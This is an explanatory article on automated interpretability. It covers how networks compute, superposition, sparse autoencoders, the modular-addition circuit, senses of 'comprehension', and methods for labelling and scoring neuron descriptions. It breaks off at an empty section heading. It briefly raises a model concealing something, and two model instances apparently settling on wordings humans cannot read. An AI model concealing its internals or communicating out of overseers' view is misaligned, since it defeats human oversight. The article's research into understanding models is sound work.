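# Automated interpretability and the limits of human understanding of complex AI systems

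## What is inside a neural network and why people cannot simply read it

Automated interpretability is the use of software, usually language models or AI agents, to produce and test explanations of the internal parts of a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a trained network turns an input into an output. The field exists because even the engineers who build these systems mostly do not know how this happens. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but do not design the abilities that result from it.

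### Weights, neurons and activations

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. It takes in a list of numbers, transforms them in stages called layers, and outputs another list of numbers. Most of the calculation is multiplication by fixed values called weights, or parameters. A neuron, which is one hidden unit in a layer, multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a fixed function. In the simplest version, this function turns any negative total into zero. If the numbers 2, −1 and 3 reach a neuron whose weights are 0.5, 1 and 0.2, the products are 1, −1 and 0.6, so the neuron outputs 0.6. If the third input changes from 3 to −3, the total falls to −0.6 and the neuron outputs zero.

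That output is the neuron's activation. "Activation" also refers to the whole list of numbers that a layer outputs for a given input. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a particular arrangement of such layers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers, or vector. In every layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a bank of neurons processes each token's vector separately and adds the results to that vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) gives the standard illustration of how these vectors are ordered: subtracting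 the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy produces a vector for Rome.

GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights and 307,200 neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. It is small by today's standards. Leading models now have millions of neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

Nobody chooses a language model's weights by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that the weights start as random values and that training gives the network one task, predicting the next word in a snippet of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct answer slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times, and nothing in it favours weights that a person could understand.

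### Having all the numbers

Anyone who has a model can look up every weight and record every activation on any input. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on each neuron, which is far more than any neuroscientist has, but adds that the numbers are still not an explanation.

The arithmetic in a neural network is elementary, and a person could check any step of it by hand. But running GPT-2 XL on a single token takes roughly one multiplication per weight, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need nearly fifty years to get the next word, and still wouldn't know why the model chose it. The arithmetic comes with no explanation of what the multiplications are for. In ordinary software that explanation exists because someone wrote each part for a purpose. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives the example of a delivery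 app that lets customers leave a tip because a programmer added that feature. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that no one can tell at a precise level why his company's own products choose one word over another.

Even a small network can be hard to read. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that other researchers had trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and carry. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which in effect turns numbers into angles and adds them by rotation. Although the researchers could see every weight, they recognised the method only in retrospect.

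Researchers can also change the numbers inside a model to see how its behaviour changes. For example, they can record a component's activations on one prompt, paste them into the model's run on another, and see whether the answer changes. They have used this method to locate where a model stores certain facts, but the results are often hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine reports cases where strong evidence placed a piece of knowledge in one part of a model, but changing a different part altered it. Some models contain many separate clusters of components that all do the same job. In others, when researchers switched one part off, other parts changed their behaviour and took over its function. So if disabling a component has no effect, researchers cannot conclude that it was doing nothing.

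A machine may be able to read what people cannot. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators claimed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced language model, could look at the raw weights of a small network and name the game that the network had learned to play. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* notes that even a specialist would struggle to do that. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the work at the Alan Turing Institute in London, in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and a rival model, Claude Opus 5.5, each named the right game in 12 trials out of 12, but did no better than chance once the researchers had shuffled the weights. The ability is therefore real, but it is shallow. When the researchers trained networks on three new games of their own, Astra could tell where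 things were on the board, which a person can also see from a simple heatmap of the first layer, but it mostly missed how the games worked. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a sceptical test of the same claims, describes such reading as local arithmetic aided by prior expectations, and reports that the model it tested did not trace the computation through the network.

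The same replication shows that Astra can also write a network's weights itself, without training. Its network for the game Breakout has 20,486 weights, only 815 of them non-zero, and many of those are large round numbers that make the neurons behave as on/off switches. In a network trained in the usual way, almost all the weights are non-zero, typically around 0.08. Two AI models, working separately and without running the Breakout network, translated it into ordinary program code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game positions that Goworek and colleagues tried. A network is readable, then, when something planned it part by part, and training involves no such planning. The networks in these experiments are also thousands of times smaller than Astra.

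### Features, and neurons that respond to several things

To explain a trained network, researchers have to break it into parts whose roles they can describe. They look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French." Researchers hoped that each neuron would represent one feature. A person could then identify that feature by showing the network many inputs and writing down what the ones that activated the neuron had in common.

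Amodei recounts that between about 2014 and 2020, researchers studying image models found neurons that detected wheels and neurons that detected cars. They also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Amodei's colleagues at Anthropic studied language models, they found a few neurons with a clear meaning, but the vast majority looked like jumbles of words and concepts. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads are no easier to interpret.

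The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share them. A network with 1,000 neurons and one feature per neuron could represent at most 1,000 features, which is few for a system that has to handle subjects as varied as cooking, case law and Bengali. It could represent far more by using combinations of neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* shows how two neurons could represent five concepts. Values of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", values of 1 and 0.5 mean "apple", and three other pairs represent the remaining concepts.

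Sharing neurons can make different inputs look the same. Suppose that a third concept, "heart", has the code (0.5, 0.5). An input with both a dog and a heart in it gives (0.5, 0) + (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 0.5), which is the code for "apple". Sharing therefore works only if the features that share neurons rarely occur together. On this account, cats and cars could share a neuron because they rarely appear in the same input, and a person who looks at that neuron alone sees nonsense because the meaning depends on the combination of neuron values.

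The layout of the connections also makes networks harder to read. In most networks, each neuron is linked to every neuron in the neighbouring layers, and what the network has learned is spread across these links. *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, an article in the German technology magazine t3n, describes an experimental model that OpenAI built with far fewer links to make it easier to follow. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, says the model is at best as capable as the company's first GPT model, from 2018.

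### The arithmetic of a sparse autoencoder

If features are combinations of neurons, researchers need a way to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a list of numbers as long as the activation vector, and the dictionary normally has many more entries than the vector has numbers.

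A toy case shows how it works. Take a layer with three neurons whose activations on some word are (2.1, 1.1, 2.9). Let the dictionary contain, among other things, an entry for "bridge", (1, 0, 1), and an entry for "San Francisco", (0, 1, 1). The autoencoder first computes a strength for every entry, in much the same way as a neuron computes its output. Say that "bridge" gets 2, "San Francisco" gets 1 and all the others get 0. It then multiplies each entry by its strength and adds up the results, which gives (2, 1, 3). That is close to the original vector but not equal to it, and the difference is the error:

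(2.1, 1.1, 2.9) = 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) + (0.1, 0.1, −0.1)

In place of three numbers that mean nothing to a reader there is now a short description (strongly "bridge", somewhat "San Francisco") and a small remainder. In general, for an activation vector *x*, dictionary entries *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, strengths *f*₁ to *f*ₘ and an error *e*,

*x* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + *e*

Training adjusts the dictionary and the rule for the strengths over a very large number of activation vectors. A common version minimizes the squared size of the error plus a penalty, which is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a number that the researcher sets. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of entries for every word, and people would understand the network no better.

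But the penalty on strength also causes the description to omit some content. Suppose the toy dictionary has another entry for "fog", (1, 1, −1). Adding it at a strength of 0.1 would remove the error completely. This would reduce the squared error by only 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03, but at a rate of 1 per unit of strength it would increase the penalty by 0.1. Training therefore leaves "fog" out, and a faint trace of fog remains in the error, where a person who reads the description will not see it.

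Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this method to extract many interpretable features from a single-layer transformer. The next year, Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found entries for immunology, coding errors and the Golden Gate Bridge. To test the bridge entry, the company added its vector to the model's internal representation of every word. Lee reports that the altered chatbot brought up the bridge whatever anyone asked it. This is better evidence than a list of matching texts because it shows that the entry affects what the model does, but it does not show that the unaltered model computes with exactly that entry. Some researchers doubt that the dictionary is necessary. Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire, quoted in *I Can See Everything*, now argues that most neurons have one recognisable meaning after all.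 Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the autoencoder's entries.

### From parts to circuits

A list of features does not show how they work together. A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that carry out an identifiable step of the computation. In the image models, the car detector received input from wheel detectors and became active when wheels appeared in the lower part of the picture, below the body of the car. Amodei gives the example of a language model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

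Circuits can reveal things that the output does not. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a line of verse that ended in "grab it", and it replied with a line that ended in "rabbit". They had expected the model to choose a rhyme when it reached the end of its line. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that their tracing tool showed features for candidate rhymes already active at the line break, before the model began its reply.

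### Why researchers automated the work

An autoencoder's dictionary comes without labels. To learn that the entry (1, 0, 1) means "bridge", someone has to look at the texts that activate it and notice the bridges. Researchers at first did this by hand, for neurons and then for dictionary entries, but there came to be too many to label this way. At ten minutes each, the neurons of GPT-2 XL would take one person about 25 working years. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which would take about 2,500 working years at the same pace, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. He also expects there to be millions of circuits, of which people had traced only a small number when he wrote. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to label neurons in *Language models can explain neurons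 in language models*. OpenAI published a written explanation for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, along with code for scoring the explanations.

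## What it would mean to comprehend a model fully

If all 307,200 of OpenAI's explanations were correct, someone who had read them would know what each neuron of GPT-2 XL responds to, but might still not know what the model would write next or why. Whether that person comprehends the model depends on what "comprehend" means. It can mean working through the model's calculation by hand, knowing what each part does, knowing the algorithm, predicting the output on new inputs, or answering one particular question about the model. Researchers often don't specify which they mean. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers regularly called models interpretable without defining the term, and that they used it for several distinct ideas.

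### Five senses of the word

Lipton calls the strictest sense of comprehension simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. The term is also used more broadly, to let the person work from an explanation of the model instead of its raw parameters. In both senses one person has to do it alone, because a thousand clerks could split up GPT-2 XL's multiplications without any of them learning anything about the model. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but fifty years for one token is too long by any standard. He also argues that no type of model is inherently interpretable, since a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Researchers have tested simulatability on people, though *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable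 Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no set protocol for doing so.

Another kind of understanding is knowing what each part does, which Lipton calls decomposability. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, describe a demanding test for it. Someone understands a part if they can describe its inputs, its outputs and what happens in between so exactly that an artificial replacement would do the same job. A community can share this kind of knowledge, with different people knowing different parts. But a part may not have a meaning of its own. In Lipton's example, a simple formula for flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether it also includes old age.

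Knowing the algorithm means knowing the steps by which the model's parts together turn an input into an output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want these steps in enough detail for a programmer to write a working program from them. They also want the program's intermediate results to match the model's activations layer by layer. An explanation that only reproduces the model's final answers meets a weaker standard, which they call behavioural faithfulness. Because an algorithm can be written down, a community can share it and, if it is long, divide it among its members.

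According to Sharkey and colleagues, people understand a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. The definition requires knowledge of mechanisms because anyone who runs a copy of the model can predict its output perfectly without knowing how it works. A team can meet this definition together if its members can combine what they know into one prediction.

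In the least demanding sense, comprehending a model means being able to answer a single question about it, such as why it turned down a particular loan application. The answer has to be correct and precise enough for its purpose, and only the person who needs it has to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that purpose matters in the other senses too, because someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a coarser explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

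### A lookup table

A lookup table lists the output for every possible input. For addition on a clock face with 113 hours, it has 113 × 113 = 12,769 rows, and anyone can find the row for 100 and 50 and read off the answer, 37. The table predicts every output perfectly, each row has an obvious meaning, and any row is quick to find if the table is in order. Lipton noticed a similar problem with decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. The whole tree can grow much faster than the path any one input takes through it. He therefore suggested two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work per prediction. A table can be enormous and still require little work per prediction.

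A table listing a chatbot's response to every possible prompt would be far too long to read. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A person could read the entire table with 12,769 rows, but still not notice that it represents addition.

The table lacks compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following earlier philosophers, tie understanding to compression. On their account, someone understands a set of observations if they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give the example of tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, though a player needs only three rules to never lose. Compression isn't enough for understanding, since a zip file is shorter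 than the original but no easier to understand. It also isn't always possible, because a table of random answers has no shorter description. If we said that a reader of such a table comprehends it fully because there is no pattern to miss, "comprehension" would mean only having a copy.

### A microprocessor

Jonas and Kording chose a system that people already understood, the MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and studied it as if it were a brain. They had a simulation of all 3,510 transistors that was accurate enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record or disable any transistor, and, as with a neural network, no data was missing.

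When Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some of the others stopped only one game, so a researcher could correctly observe that disabling a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, yet wrongly conclude that the transistor is specific to that game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game needs at start-up and another does not, and Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would hold for other games. They also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the examples they show had a direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of all the activity did pick out the chip's clock signal and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but this revealed little about how the chip processes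 information.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes what engineers know about the MOS 6502 chip. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers (small stores) to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Universities teach this to undergraduates. Nobody has to think about all 3,510 transistors at once, because at each level a person can ignore the one below. This is probably the best evidence that people can fully comprehend a complicated machine, and they do so collectively, with agreed names for the modules and textbooks that describe them.

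Unlike a trained network, the chip has a modular design created by a small team. Jonas and Kording also applied standard methods naively and tested them on a narrow task. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. The study shows that a researcher can have complete data and causally test every part but still not discover the algorithm, though it does not prove that such experiments fail on neural networks.

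### A network that adds

The small transformer that learned modular addition is the standard example of a recovered algorithm. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock face with 113 hours. It has one layer, 512 neurons and roughly 225,000 weights (calculated from its dimensions). The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums.

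To add by rotation, the network gives each number *a* a place on a circle: at a frequency *k*, its angle is 2π*ka*/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. Its middle stages combine the sines and cosines of *a* and *b* into those of *a* + *b*, using the identity

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and the matching one for sines. The last stage gives every candidate answer *c* a score of

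cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right answer.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the answer that is off by 8 scores 1.4 in total and the right one scores 5.

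Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening in the network. When they removed the five frequencies, its performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else from the output scores, its error fell by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas without losing accuracy. This is much stronger evidence than anything in the chip experiments, because replacing that many neurons would probably have reduced accuracy if the account were wrong.

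In 2023, researchers wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm a network uses for modular addition. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. The 2023 account described the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons, but checking that the layer does its job still required running it on every input. Yip and colleagues call this a "null interpretation", and it amounts to a lookup table for one component. In a variant of the network, they found that each neuron contributes a thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of the rectangles approximates the area under the curve, which the next stage needs. This let them prove limits on the layer's error without trying all the inputs.

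*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports preliminary evidence that the better people understand a small model, the less computation they need to prove how well it performs. The amount of computation can therefore be used to test how well people know the model's algorithm. The main obstacle so far is that small errors without any pattern accumulate through the proof and weaken the guarantee.

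Researchers also disagree about which algorithm such networks use. The variant that Yip and colleagues studied averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, and it had been considered a different method. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one in every set. These descriptions are compatible because they apply at different levels, just as a chip can be described as adding two numbers or as opening particular gates.

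Networks trained to do modular multiplication, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, had seemed hard to interpret because their weights appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the mathematical transform used to analyze them. Under a transform suited to multiplication, the same weights use only a few frequencies, and the networks turn out to multiply by converting the problem into addition. A network may therefore look unintelligible because of the tools people have used to study it.

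Someone can comprehend this small network in one sense without comprehending it in the others. Anyone who knows that it adds correctly can predict its output without looking inside it. Simulating it from its weights would take a person two or three days of multiplication. Its algorithm fits on a page, but Nanda and colleagues note that finding it took a great deal of manual work, even though the network performs only one task.

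### Understanding the training instead of the weights

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least for now, people best understand a network through its architecture, its learning rule, its objective and the source of its data. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. Students who learn what those lines do can build variants and apply them to new problems, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the trained weights.

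Lillicrap and Kording's argument again rests on compression. Much of what a capable network has to learn consists of separate facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no short rule generates such facts. They also reject a hopeful comparison with physics. Temperature and pressure can summarise a gas without describing single atoms because the atoms are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique. They don't claim to have proved their case, and allow that someone may yet find a language in which people can describe trained networks compactly.

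The modular-addition network suggests that knowing a network's training recipe is not enough to understand it. Researchers knew the recipe for such networks completely and were still puzzled by what happened during training. The networks memorised the training sums, did badly on all others for thousands of rounds, and then suddenly got nearly everything right. Nanda and colleagues explained the jump by reading the weights. The circular method had been forming gradually alongside the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped only when training removed those answers. Knowledge of the weights therefore explained the training, which is the reverse of what Lillicrap and Kording propose. Lipton had already objected that people do not really understand why deep learning's training methods work. The recipe is useful for building the next network, but a user can't learn from it why the present one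 gave a particular answer.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the search inside the trained network and say it should produce mechanistic explanations, which they define by four properties. Such an explanation is model-level: it concerns the network itself, not the prompts, tools and other software around it. It is ontic, meaning it refers to things that really exist in the network rather than convenient fictions. It is causal-mechanistic, so it follows the process from input to output without unexplained gaps. And it is falsifiable, so an experiment could show it to be wrong. The "Donkey Kong transistor" fails as an explanation because nothing connects the transistor to the game step by step. The 2023 account of modular addition had one unexplained gap, at the layer of neurons.

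This definition does not guarantee that people can understand the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore state a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence in a certain "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think at least the weak form must be true for the field to succeed, but they offer no arguments for either form.

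The principle assumes that people have enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools for thinking. It is modelled on the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can imitate any other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the physicist David Deutsch, hope for a similar result about minds. But the computing result assumes unlimited time and memory. With unlimited time, a person could also run GPT-2 XL by hand, so the conjecture is only interesting if the explanations are much shorter than the calculation. The conjecture also cannot be tested yet, because nobody has defined the complexity classes, and a defender could always assign an unintelligible model to a different class from ours.

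"Human-understandable" could also mean understandable by one person or by many people collectively. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the old worry that science has become so specialised that no single person understands all of it. Most people would still say that humanity understands a great deal of science, and it would be odd to set a stricter standard for understanding neural networks.

### A working definition

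From here on, a model is fully comprehensible to humans if people can obtain an explanation of it that meets four conditions:

- It is faithful: its steps match what the model actually computes.
- It is complete: at a stated level of precision, it accounts for everything in the computation that affects the model's behaviour.
- It is much shorter than the weights or a list of inputs and outputs, and people can find it with an effort they can afford.
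- People can learn it, check it against the model and use it to predict what the model will do on new inputs. They may use paper and ordinary software, but they may not simply take another AI system's word for it.

A community can understand a model fully without any one member knowing the whole explanation, as engineers do with a processor, provided that someone understands each part and someone understands how the parts fit together. The explanation of the modular-addition network comes close to this standard if it only has to account for the network's answers, but not if it has to cover every neuron, since 79 of the 512 did not fit the formulas well.

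A model that does not meet the definition may still be comprehensible in a weaker sense. People can know how a developer trained it, what some of its parts do, or how it will behave on a limited range of inputs. They can also get a reliable answer to one important question, such as whether the model is concealing something. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have turned towards narrower questions of this kind.

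## How automated tools describe the parts of a network

Most automated tools supply only one piece of such an explanation. They describe what a single part does and score how well the description fits. The part is usually a neuron or an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and from here on "unit" means either. Most of these tools build on OpenAI's 2023 procedure for labelling the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

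### Describing a neuron and testing the description

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how researchers ran GPT-2 XL, the subject model, on 50,000 texts and picked out the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. They gave these texts to GPT-4, the explainer model, together with the neuron's activation on each token, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to. The explainer wrote better descriptions from these texts than from random ones, although random texts would have been a fairer sample of the neuron's behaviour.

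A plausible description may still be wrong, so the researchers tested each one. They gave it, without the real activations, to another instance of GPT-4, called the simulator. For each token in a text, the simulator predicted the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The description scored higher the closer these predictions were to the real activations. This is Lipton's simulatability test applied to a single neuron, with a language model instead of a person.

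Suppose that a unit responds to the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't", an example that EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source AI tools, uses to show how descriptions go wrong. A description can be too broad ("the word 'stop'") or too narrow ("'stop' after 'don't'"). Take the sentence "Please don't stop at the bus stop" and count each word as one token. The activations in this table are invented:

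| | Please | don't | stop | at | the | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Predicted from "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the predictions *p*. With *ā* and *p̄* for their averages, it is

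*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²)

The real activations average 1. They differ from that average by −1, −1, 5, −1, −1, −1 and 0, and the squares add up to 30. The predictions from the broad description average 2 and differ from it by −2, −2, 5, −2, −2, −2 and 5, and the squares add up to 70. Multiplying the two sets of differences token by token and adding the products gives 35, so the broad description scores 35/√(30 × 70), or 0.76. For the exact description, the products also add up to 35 but the squares add up to only 42, so the score is 35/√(30 × 42), or 0.99. The exact description loses nothing for predicting 7 where the real value is 6, because correlation does not depend on the overall scale.

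If the sentence had ended in "bus depot", both descriptions would have led to the same predictions and so the same score. A test can catch a description that is too broad only if its texts include cases like the bus stop. OpenAI's researchers usually scored descriptions on a mixture of strong examples and random texts. They also tried random texts alone, but most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample contains little to predict.

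Researchers used correlation in place of ablation scoring, a stricter test that was impractical to run widely. In ablation scoring, they replace the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while the subject model runs, and measure how much the model's next-word probabilities shift. They compare this with the shift caused by replacing the activations with the neuron's average. If the predictions cause a shift of 0.02 and the average causes one of 0.10, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht report that the researchers found correlation a reasonable proxy for this test.

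Most scores were low. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions reached 0.8, and OpenAI concedes that most of the neurons described by those 1,000 are not very interesting. Descriptions written by people scored better than GPT-4's. Scores rose when the researchers asked GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply as the subject model got larger. This is a bad sign for the method, because its inventors hoped to use it on OpenAI's largest models.

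The researchers also searched for units that were easier to describe. They started from a random combination of neurons, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the combination to fit the description better, and repeated the two steps. In one layer, the resulting combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. Some of that gain is expected because the procedure adjusts the combinations to raise the same score used to evaluate them.

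*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), raises the more basic objection that the simulator is itself an opaque language model. A high score may therefore reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the description. The two GPT-4 instances could even have settled on wordings that work for the simulator but mean nothing to a human reader. OpenAI's researchers checked for this by asking people to compare descriptions, and found that people preferred the ones with higher scores.

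### Detection and fuzzing

Autoencoders made the cost of scoring a bigger problem, because one dictionary can have hundreds of thousands of entries. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source system for such dictionaries. An open model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads 40 short passages that activate an entry and writes the description, for about $200 per million entries. Scoring a description by simulation costs far more than writing it.

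Paulo and colleagues designed tests that need less computation, using the fact that each entry is active in fewer than one in 10,000 passages. They reason that a good description should above all separate the passages that activate an entry from those that don't, and that the entry's exact strength on each token matters less. In detection scoring, a language model reads the description and a mixture of passages and tries to identify which ones activate the entry.

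If five of ten passages activate the "stop" unit, the scoring model might use the broad description to pick all five, plus three passages about bus stops. Its recall, the share of activating passages it finds, is then 5/5, and its precision, the share of its picks that are right, is 5/8. The two are usually combined into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.77 here. With the narrow description, the model might miss two "won't stop" passages but make no wrong picks, giving a recall of 3/5, a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.75. Both kinds of mistake lower F1, whereas EleutherAI considers simulation scoring biased toward recall, meaning that it tends to accept broad descriptions. Many studies that use human judges have the same bias. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a paper on image models, points out that most such studies check a description only against the inputs that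 activate a neuron most strongly.

Fuzzing applies the same idea to single tokens. The scoring model receives passages with some words marked and predicts whether the marked words activate the unit. A description that names the right words but leaves out their context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so a gap between the two scores shows what kind of error the description contains.

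Using Llama 3.1 70B to score 100,000 entries costs an estimated 588 dollars for detection, 676 for fuzzing, and 3,600 to 18,700 for simulation, depending on how the simulator works. Detection and fuzzing match human judgment about as well as simulation, or better. When Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well descriptions fitted 700 passages, the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. A test that compares numerical summaries of the description and the passages costs about 50 dollars, but its correlation was only 0.32.

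The system's descriptions depend heavily on which examples the explainer model is given. Given only the strongest activations, it writes concise descriptions that don't fit weaker ones. Examples of every strength lead to descriptions that cover more activations but are often too vague. The explainer is also given only 32 tokens at a time, so it probably misses units that respond to something spread over a page. The choice of explainer mattered less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not do much better than Llama 3.1 70B, and both models wrote descriptions that resembled a person's.

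A description can also score low because the unit responds to unrelated things, so no description will fit it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a test that doesn't use descriptions. A person or a model sees several passages that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and has to identify the one that doesn't. On 56 units, people's accuracy on this test had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores. Fuzzing may therefore largely measure how coherent the unit is, regardless of its description.

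### Describing what a unit does to the output

All these tests examine what makes a unit active. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that this leaves out what the activity is for. A neuron that responds to full stops would fit the description "full stops" whether it prepares the model to capitalise the next word or counts sentences.

Some units are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a dictionary entry in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, but no simple description covers the texts that activate it. An explainer could describe those texts exactly only by retracing how the model predicts a word about reputation, which could be very hard in a capable model. To describe the effect, it only has to identify which words become more frequent.

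Intervention scoring tests descriptions of this kind. The subject model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once while researchers alter the unit's activation. A scoring model then estimates how probable the description is given each continuation, and the score is the average gain in the logarithm of that probability. If the altered text raises the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the gain is ln 10, or about 2.3. A strong enough intervention makes the model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions that shift the model's probabilities by the same amount.

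Units with low fuzzing scores had a slight tendency to have high intervention scores. Some units that look meaningless from their inputs can therefore be described by their effects on the model's output. As a check, intervention scores were also measured for a randomly initialized autoencoder and for randomly assigned descriptions, and they were clearly lower. Intervention scores are also more useful than fuzzing scores to anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour.

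### Agents that run experiments

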